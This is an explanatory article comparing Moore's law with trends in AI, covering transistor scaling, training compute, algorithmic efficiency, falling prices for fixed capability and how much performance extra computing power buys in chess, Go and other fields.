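# Moore's law and AI progress: whether machine intelligence doubles

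## What does Moore's law say, and why did it hold?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, put the rate at one doubling a year in 1965 and one every two years in 1975. The industry stayed close to the second rate for roughly half a century. Computing got so cheap that the law became the standard example of fast, predictable technical progress, and people writing about artificial intelligence (AI) now often use it as a yardstick.

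The most common comparison today starts from work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, is mostly software work. METR's researchers time skilled people on the tasks, then estimate how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete half of the time. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an online explainer last updated in March 2026, puts the doubling time for this task length at seven months over 2019–2025 and four months over 2024–2025. Kevin Roose of the New York Times compared METR's chart with Moore's law in an April 2026 article, which also ran as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and asked what it would mean if the curve kept climbing in the same way. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote of "the Moore's Law of AI" and said that the models seem to be doubling "their ability to do complex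 and useful tasks" every few months, which is a larger claim than a doubling of task length.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had gone further still in February 2023. His post, which The AI Plug's *#5 Elon battles "Woke AI"* reproduces, suggested that Moore's law might soon have a successor, under which "the amount of intelligence in the universe doubles every 18 months". Altman offered this as a possibility, and he gave no unit in which anyone could count intelligence. Two years later he turned to prices. The blogger Simon Willison quotes him as writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, against "2x every 18 months" for Moore's law. (The usual figure for the law is two years, as TechRadar's *Sam Altman says AI is progressing faster than Moore's law* has it.)

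Task length, ability, intelligence and price are four different quantities. Moore counted something else again.

### What Moore counted

An integrated circuit is a single piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, chiefly transistors, which act as switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a circuit should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components to a simple circuit lowers the cost of each, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. But more components also make it more likely that one fails and ruins the whole circuit, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.

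The number of components at that minimum had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per circuit by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964. Moore (1995) recalled in *1995 SPIE Speech* that the first point was a single transistor. Sixteen yearly doublings from one component in 1959 give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975.

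So the original law is about economics as much as engineering. It describes the number of components at which each is cheapest, not the largest number a laboratory could fit on a chip at any price. Moore's forecast was close. He expected ten doublings in ten years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine.

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a 65,000-fold increase since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Finer structures had contributed a factor of about 32. The first integrated circuits of 1961 had lines about 25 micrometres wide, while the 1975 memory chip he used for comparison had lines of 5 micrometres. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design. He thought designers had nearly used up this largest contribution, since the newest memory chips left hardly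 any silicon unused, so further growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. Mollick (2006) quotes his revised forecast: "the new slope might approximate a doubling every two years".

That rate held well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 billion. That is about a 35 million-fold increase, or 25 doublings in 51 years, one every 24 months. But "Moore's law" commonly refers to either transistors per chip or transistors per square millimetre. The H100 has some 68 times the area of the 4004, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about 19 times, or once every 32 months.

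### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. For T = 24, that factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.41, which means growth of 41% a year. A quantity that grows by a factor of R over some period doubles log₂R times, so its doubling time is the length of the period divided by log₂R. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) instead expresses the rate as doublings per year and takes 0.5 as the Moore-like rate. Altman's tenfold yearly fall in price amounts to a halving every 3.6 months.

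| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 32× | Moore's revision of 1975 |
| 18 months | 1.59× | 102× | Altman's wording of Moore's law |
| 12 months | 2× | 1,024× | Moore's forecast of 1965 |
| 7 months | 3.3× | about 145,000× | AI Digest, task length, 2019–2025 |
| 4 months | 8× | about 1.1 billion× | AI Digest, task length, 2024–2025 |

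The last two entries in the ten-year column are calculated from the doubling times, because nobody has observed either trend for ten years. They show that a few months' difference in the doubling time greatly changes the total growth. Roose's article, for instance, describes Moore as predicting a doubling every year and says the observation held for more than 50 years. Fifty yearly doublings would have multiplied the number of components by about a million billion. Doubling every two years, the rate that actually held, gives a factor of about 34 million over the same period.

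Exponential growth looks like a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor instead of adding the same amount. If the quantity at time t is q₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, its logarithm to base 2 is log₂q₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. As EEJournal points out, Moore's 1965 graph had such an axis, with each step representing one doubling. METR's chart usually has a logarithmic axis too. This format makes a steady trend easy to see but a slowdown easy to miss. If the doubling time lengthens from 24 months to 30, the line becomes only slightly less steep, but after ten years the quantity is half what it would otherwise have been.

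### What people confuse with the transistor count

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, but many accounts of it are about speed. Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?* describes chips as doubling their "processing power" every two years, and WikiChip lists microprocessor performance and clock frequency among the things people wrongly read into the law. The 18-month figure comes from the same confusion between component counts and speed. David House, an Intel executive, used it for chip performance, reasoning that transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous. Moore later denied ever having said 18 months.

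The confusion was harmless for about thirty years because the quantities rose together. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, describing an effect that engineers call Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its operating voltage by the same factor, the transistor has 1/k of the capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt) and can switch k times as often. Its power consumption is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so it falls to (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² of the original. Since k² as many transistors now fit into the same area, the power per unit of area does not change. With k = 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area, running about 40% faster, with no additional heat. Moore had written in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows it to run faster at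 the same power per unit area.

It ended in the mid-2000s because supply voltages stopped falling at around one volt. A transistor needs a certain minimum voltage to distinguish on from off, and lowering that threshold exponentially increases the current that leaks through the transistor when it is switched off. With a constant voltage, the power per transistor in the calculation above becomes (1/k) × 1 × k = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so a chip with twice as many in the same area gives off twice the heat.

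Transistor counts went on doubling after this, but the quantities that had risen with them no longer did so at the same pace.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, has nearly stopped rising. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) attributes most of the earlier growth in performance to rising clock speed. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and its fastest desktop chip of 2024 peaks at 6.2. That is less than one doubling in twenty years, compared with the ten that Moore's law would give.

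The speed of a single program slowed as well. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in the 2017 edition of their textbook *Computer Architecture*, put the growth of single-processor performance at 52% a year between 1986 and 2003, which is a doubling every 20 months, and at 3.5% a year after 2015, which is a doubling every 20 years. Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. That helps only where a program can split its work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster and no number of cores will make it more than 10 times faster. (The mathematics behind modern AI models splits unusually well, which is one reason why AI kept gaining from larger chips when ordinary software did not.)

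Computing also became more energy efficient. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) cites the engineer Jonathan Koomey's finding that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years. Koomey later estimated that each doubling after 2000 took well over two years.

Cost per computation is another separate measure, which depends on a chip's price, how long it lasts, how heavily it is used and what electricity costs. It is the measure most relevant to AI. Developers buy computation for training, which sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to get answers. Both take trillions of arithmetic operations, and a developer with a fixed budget cares about the price of those operations and hardly at all about how many transistors perform them.

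### Why the doubling lasted

Moore's law could hold only because components had room to shrink. In 1965 they were far larger than silicon allows them to be, and cutting a component's length and width by about 30% halves its area. Moore thought there was no fundamental barrier to making nearly every circuit on a wafer work. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. That was a fair description for several decades, although the effort turned out to be very large.

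A growing market paid for this progress. Cheaper components made new products possible (Moore's article lists home computers and "personal portable communications equipment"), and sales of those products financed the next generation of factories. Kressel, writing for the OECD, reports that a single transistor sold for one dollar in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them later cost under three. Economists describe the pattern more generally as Wright's law, under which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, as it did for chips, the cost falls by a steady percentage each year. On this reading, the steady pace depended on demand continuing to grow. According to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, the supply of computing power grew exponentially in the 1980s and 1990s and people looked for uses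 for it, whereas with AI, demand is now growing exponentially and it is uncertain whether supply can keep up.

The industry also used the law as a plan. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), new materials and new design software from different companies at about the same time. A supplier earns nothing by being two years early and holds up everyone else by being two years late. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published a shared roadmap of the dimensions chips should reach each year and the technical problems to be solved. The roadmap became international at the end of that decade, and its last edition appeared in 2016. Lu calls Moore's law a coordination device for this reason, and *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* describes the industry's "consensus and commitment" to the doubling. Mollick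 quotes a description of the law as "the only stable ruler" that companies had, but finds such praise curious because the actual record so often departed from the law. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) is more critical, arguing that an interesting observation had become a "sacred standard" that narrowed what physicists chose to study. The trend was partly self-fulfilling, because firms had agreed on the target and spent whatever it took to hit it.

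*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), estimates how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. The economists treated the growth rate of transistor counts, about 35% a year, as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They measured the number of researchers by dividing the relevant companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 this effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Since the growth rate did not rise, the productivity of each researcher must have fallen by the same factor, or about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The steady doubling of transistor counts therefore depended on exponential growth in research effort. Had the industry held that effort at its 1971 level, the doubling would have slowed drastically.

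### Where density and cost stand now

People disagree about whether Moore's law is over, partly because they have different quantities in mind. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, declared it finished after a solid fifty-year run. Kressel wrote that progress in density at the historical rate "is reaching an end". Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, compares the limit to a wall that is soft at first and then hardens, and bets on perhaps twenty more years of high but gradually slowing growth.

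The figures for the newest chips fit Zhang's picture of a gradual slowdown better than an abrupt end. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its N2 process at the end of 2025. TSMC says a typical chip made in N2 has a little over 15% more transistors per unit of area than one made in N3E, which entered production about two years earlier. At that pace density would take about ten years to double, far longer than 24 months. A single step is weak evidence for a long-run rate, however, and the average hides a difference between components. Logic circuits have shrunk faster than this, while the memory cells that fill much of a modern chip have barely shrunk.

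The number of transistors per product has held up better, because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100, but it consists of two pieces with 104 billion each, made with a process closely related to the H100's. Moore's law therefore still holds for transistors per package, but not for transistors per square millimetre.

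Cost is harder to determine, since manufacturers do not publish what they charge for a wafer. Milind Shah of Google estimated at an industry conference in late 2023 that the cost per transistor had stayed roughly flat since the chip generation of about 2012. If he is right, the economic half of the law, which Moore began with, stopped holding more than ten years before the half about transistor counts. Lu concludes that AI can no longer rely on better transistors alone, and that more of the gain in efficiency has to come from lower-precision arithmetic, memory design, software and model structure.

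### What a comparable regularity would need

Moore's law earned its reputation because companies could plan around it, not because it was fast. Some fairly specific features made that planning possible, and any trend in AI would need to share them to be called a Moore's law.

1. A countable unit with a true zero. A chip can have no transistors at all, and 2,000 are twice as many as 1,000. Temperature in degrees Celsius lacks this property, since 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which has a zero but also a ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Understanding AI gives 13.4% for the best model at its release in early 2025 and 44.7% for a later one, which leaves room for one more doubling and no second. METR's measure is in hours and has no such ceiling, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation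 and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that it is a statistical estimate, whereas Moore's law rests on the direct measurement of a physical quantity.

2. A fixed definition. Moore's law is itself an imperfect model here. Moore counted components at minimum cost, Intel's *Press Kit* counts transistors "with minimal rise in cost", Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* counts transistors for the same price, and others count them per unit of area. These versions agreed closely enough for decades and have now come apart. In AI the danger is greater, because researchers replace their benchmarks every few years as models reach the top of the scale.

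3. Many doublings. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages, so a few doublings prove little. Moore had about six when he published and was extrapolating boldly. The count from the 4004 to the H100 is 25.

4. A stable rate. Moore's rate changed once, in the 1970s, and then kept near two years for decades. AI Digest's doubling time fell from seven months to four within a single data set, which is good news for anyone who hopes for fast progress, but makes the trend a poorer instrument for planning.

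5. A known mechanism. Engineers knew why shrinking a transistor made it cheaper and faster, and so they could say in advance what would bring each benefit to an end. Clock speed is the example to keep in mind: it rose as reliably as the transistor count for thirty years, and stopped when the voltage could fall no further. Nothing comparable stands behind METR's line. Nguyen and Fithian note that the release dates of the models play no part in the statistical estimate, so that the exponential growth is an entirely empirical finding.

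## Which inputs and prices of AI follow regular doublings?

A Moore's law in AI is most likely to appear in the resources that go into a model and the prices people pay to use one. These are measured in arithmetic operations and dollars, which anyone can count and which have no upper limit, while most AI benchmarks have a maximum score.

### Training compute

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis, gave the first widely quoted doubling time for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI fitted this trend to a small number of record-setting systems, and the pace did not last. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010,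 doubling every 5.6 months, and attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, is slightly higher. *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5-fold growth a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The 90% confidence interval is 4- to 6-fold a year, so the doubling time probably lies between 4.6 and 6 months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found similar recent growth, 4- to 5-fold a year, whether it looked at all notable models, frontier models, top language models or the top models within leading companies.

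The evidence is weakest for the newest part of this curve, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their latest models. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On a trend of 5-fold growth a year, a run five times as large should have followed by then, but outsiders cannot check whether one did. Spending offers some indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes estimates from November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums are a loose guide to the size of any single training run, because companies also need compute to run their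 models for customers.

### Faster chips, more chips, longer runs

The compute of a training run is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the run. Chips never reach their full speed in practice, but the share they reach has changed little. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for the leading models since 2018. Chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year (range 1.36 to 1.48), the number of chips 1.69-fold (1.5 to 1.91) and training time 1.53-fold (1.37 to 1.71). On a logarithmic scale, where the three contributions add up, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth, more chips for about two fifths and longer training for a third.

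Moore's law is a doubling every two years, or growth of 1.41-fold a year. If developers had kept the number of chips and the length of training constant, training compute would have doubled at that rate instead of every five or six months.

The other two factors cannot grow at these rates for long. If a training run lasts 100 days now, five more years of 1.53-fold annual growth would lengthen it to about 840 days, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. The number of chips depends on how many the industry can make. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If the largest training run grows 5-fold a year while the supply of new computing power grows 2.5-fold, its share of that supply doubles every year. Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through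 2030, which is possible as long as one run uses a small fraction of the world's AI chips, but four doublings would make that fraction 16 times as large.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips, after inflation, grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 21 months. It divided the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. The 90% interval, 36% to 66% a year, includes the 41% of Moore's law. This is thin evidence for a steady rate, because performance per dollar rose only about 2.5-fold in total, a little more than one doubling. Growth was also uneven, at just 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives much the same pace. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance,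 a 37-fold gain per dollar in about nine years, or one doubling every 21 months.

These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets. Running a model also requires memory and fast connections between chips, and hardware has improved faster by measures that include them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year when plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

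### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also need less compute than they used to for the same level of performance, an improvement known as algorithmic efficiency. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the classic estimate in 2020. They trained newer image-recognition networks until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and counted the operations this took. They found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Lu cites this result as one of several AI trends at least as fast as Moore's law, but stresses that AI has no single accepted pace.

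For language models, the estimates run from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

Two different methods give estimates at the low end. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and data, with an added term for the year. They found in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed error halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. They measured how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and arrived at an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year. But this figure is for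 running a model, whereas Ho's team estimated the saving in training one, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

A later Epoch AI estimate, which relates training compute to benchmark results instead of prediction error, is 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold (a doubling about every two months). In 2025, Aaron Scher estimated 16- to 60-fold a year by finding the least training compute any model had needed to reach each level of capability by a given date.

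These researchers are partly measuring different things. Prediction error shows how well a model has learned to continue text. Benchmark scores also rise with later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and to reason, and with practice on questions that resemble the test. Scher's method follows the most efficient model at each date instead of a typical one. It can also miss compute that went into the training data. If a small model takes 10²⁴ operations to train but learns from exercises written by a large model that took 10²⁶, the calculation counts only the 10²⁴. Scher's figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast competitors can catch up with a known capability, but it probably exaggerates how much further the leading developer can get on a fixed budget.

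In a separate 2025 paper, Gundlach and other colleagues tried to account for the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, which Ho's team had put at about 22,000-fold. They tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates from the literature for the rest, but could explain less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could eventually account for came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. The size of an efficiency gain therefore depends on the scale at which one measures it, and there may be no single yearly rate for all models.

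A related trend, the "densing law", concerns the size of models, measured in parameters, the internal values that training sets. Researchers at Tsinghua University defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to perform equally well, so a model with 7 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. The highest density among new models has doubled about every three months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pace as a halving every three months in the size of the smallest model that can solve a given difficult task. The law has some of the same weaknesses as Scher's estimate, since small models often learn from the output of large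 ones and developers can train them towards the benchmarks. It describes how small a model of a given quality can be, not how good the best model is.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Smaller models are cheaper to run, which makes AI easier to compare with Moore's original claim about the cheapest way to make a component. The nearest equivalent in AI is the cheapest way to get a given result. Researchers can track this by choosing a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it each time new models appear.

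Developers charge by the token, which is a few letters or a short word. List prices per token are easy to compare but not very informative on their own. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 in June 2020, at $60 per million tokens, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, at $0.10. The price therefore halved every six months, and the newer model is also far better. But the paper's data also include models at $0.01 and $150 per million tokens, so the result depends heavily on which two models are compared.

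Researchers track the price of AI by holding performance constant. Vonng's *A price list for 2036* cites the densing-law paper's calculation that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.075 per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024, halving every 2.6 months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites nearly the same fall from Stanford's AI Index, but over 23 months, which works out to a halving every 2.8 months. Epoch AI compared several levels of performance on six benchmarks and found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

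Prices per token leave out how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can be expensive per question even when their price per token is low. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's prices by the tokens it had used to complete a benchmark. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates are larger, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to their own use of token counts, later starting date and much larger number of models per benchmark. On the science questions, the fall ranged from 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band of scores to 31-fold in the highest. The software engineering estimate rests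 on only 19 models.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI extended the approach in September 2026. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, taking token use into account. They found that this cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Answering one of the science questions at a high level of accuracy cost about $0.30 in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. By comparison, the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, halving every 20 months. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the two trends do not overlap, since the computing series ends in 2001 and the AI data start in 2023.

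The 13-fold rate is also an average of a decline that slows over time. According to Pplware, the cost of a given level of performance fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. The halving time therefore rose from about two months to more than five. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first developer to offer a capability can charge extra for it until competitors arrive.

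All these calculations assume a buyer who switches at once to the cheapest adequate model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, using 21,024 list prices. Following each model's own price from month to month, as statistical agencies often do, gives a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This method misses improvements in capability, because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu therefore estimated a capability score for every model from public benchmarks and found that, at constant capability, the price of a token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. That is a halving every 16 months, much closer to Moore's law than to Emberson and Roodman's rate. Averaging over the whole market explains only part of the difference, because Zhu also followed the cheapest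 models above two levels of capability and found falls of just 37% and 57% a year. The periods and capability levels also differ.

Zhu's price index fell unevenly. Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, when Zhu's price data first include models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, which had come out the month before. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. The rate of decline also depended on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale may have leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it cut the yearly fall from 59% to 32%.

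The data don't show whether the price of a completed task is rising or falling. Zhu estimated the trend over three windows and found that the price rose by about 36% a year from April 2025, more than doubled yearly from September 2025, and fell by 38% a year from March 2026. The interval for every estimate includes zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu withdrew the per-task result in the paper's first version for this reason, and notes that the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest routes. Emberson and Roodman's estimate therefore stands for the kind of buyer it describes.

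### Why cheaper answers are not the same as better models

When the price of a fixed capability falls, a dollar buys more answers of the same quality. Unlike extra transistors, which make a chip more powerful, extra answers from a weak model do not usually solve a problem that is too hard for that model.

The best models can also improve while the cost of running them rises. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the cost of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. To find out how much progress came from such spending, the researchers also estimated the growth in scores with the cost of a run held constant. This removed about half of the progress on the science questions, but much less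 on mathematics and software.

Competition can lower prices even when nobody's best model has improved. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* similarly says of Emberson and Roodman's result that the cost of producing a capability need not fall as fast as its price.

People disagree about how much the high cost of new capabilities matters. One argument is that AI now improves mainly by using more computation for each answer, which users pay for every time, whereas the cost of training is spread across all users. Epoch AI replies that these costs can be significant at first but are unlikely to persist, because the price of any given capability falls so quickly. This reply is convincing for existing capabilities, but it doesn't address how quickly new ones will appear.

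### How close the trends come to Moore's law

| Quantity | Period | Change per year | Doubling or halving time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× (4–6×) | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49× (1.36–1.66×) | 21 months | Epoch AI |
| Compute needed for a fixed prediction error | 2012–2023 | about ÷3 | 8 months | Ho and colleagues |
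| Cost of a fixed score, models on the cost frontier | 2024–2025 | ÷5 to ÷10 | 3.6–5.2 months | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Cost of a fixed score, cheapest route | since 2023 | ÷13 | 3.2 months | Emberson and Roodman |
| Price per token at constant capability, whole market | 2025–2026 | ÷1.7 (÷1.1 to ÷2.4) | 16 months | Zhu |

Training compute has most of the five properties that made Moore's law useful for planning. Its unit, the operation, has a true zero. Growth of 4.4-fold a year produces about 32 doublings in 15 years, more than the 25 doublings in transistor count between Intel's 4004 and Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's estimates of the growth rate have stayed between 4- and 5-fold a year. The definition of the unit has become a little less firm, because chips now do much of their arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers, so an operation is not always the same amount of work.

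Training compute grows mainly because developers spend more on each run. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold, almost exactly the growth in training compute, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the trend on a logarithmic scale. Moore's law also needed a growing research effort, but that effort made every later component cheaper, whereas spending on a training run pays for only that run, and the next one costs more. Developers can keep this doubling going for as long as investors fund it, but it doesn't measure what the extra computation achieves.

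Chip performance per dollar is the direct successor of Moore's law and improves at nearly the same rate, although the quarterly series is still very short. Algorithmic efficiency has a clear meaning for a single task at a single scale, but estimates of its improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so there is no agreed rate that could be called stable.

The price of a fixed capability is measured in a good unit, and it has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, which already amounts to about 11 halvings. It does worse on the other properties because its definition rests on benchmarks that developers can train for, its rate of decline depends on the age of the capability, the difficulty of the task and the kind of buyer, and several mechanisms drive the decline. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger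 competition. The part due to competition will end when sellers have no margin left to cut.

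## What does doubling the computing power do to performance?

Doubling the computing power behind a system makes it better, but rarely twice as good. Computer chess has the longest record of this, because programmers can run the same program at several speeds and count the wins.

### Chess and Go

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which are estimated from game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% in games between them. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra level of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Each extra level added less above 2,000, which was roughly the rating of the best programs in 1980. Searching one level deeper requires about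 six times as much speed, so 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling.

This happens because each extra level of search multiplies the number of positions. If it multiplies them by six, d levels contain about 6^d positions, so the depth a program can reach rises only with the logarithm of its speed. Mind Matters' *Moore or Less* gives a more extreme example. A computer that can try every combination of 100,000 bits in a year can manage only 100,001 bits once it is twice as fast, because each additional bit doubles the number of combinations. The example doesn't carry over to deep learning, although the article applies it there, because training changes a neural network in small steps that reduce its error and never tries all the combinations.

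Estimates for stronger chess programs are mostly lower. In 2008 a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace attributes about 30 of those points to the operating system, which leaves about 30 for each of the three doublings. In a direct test described in the online post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the 2013 version of the program Stockfish gained 189 points from eight times the computing power, or 63 per doubling.

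Go programs show the same pattern. Grace cites experiments with programs that choose a move by simulating many games to the end. Doubling the number of simulations added roughly 100 rating points in the middle of the range, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program with half the computing power. The gain shrank with further doublings.

In chess, better software has contributed about as much as faster hardware. Chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Grace attributes roughly half of that to hardware, but warns that the estimates are very noisy. In the Stockfish test, hardware accounted for 30–50% of the progress between 2013 and 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in that period, but the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times the computing power to match its 2021 successor.

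### Weather, proteins and oil wells

Board games are unusual in having fixed rules and a clear winner, so Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, also compared computing power with results in three practical fields. They estimated how much each result improved when computing power grew tenfold. The last column converts their estimates to a single doubling.

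| Field | Measure | Per tenfold increase | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | +73 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | +74 |
| Weather | Error of the three-day temperature forecast | −⅓ °F | −0.1 °F |
| Protein folding | Prediction score | +6.7 points | +2 points |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | +43 points | +13 points |

In all five fields, performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Economists more often assume a power law, in which doubling the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Thompson, Ge and Manso also fitted a power law and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, so doubling computing power raised performance by between 1% and 8%.

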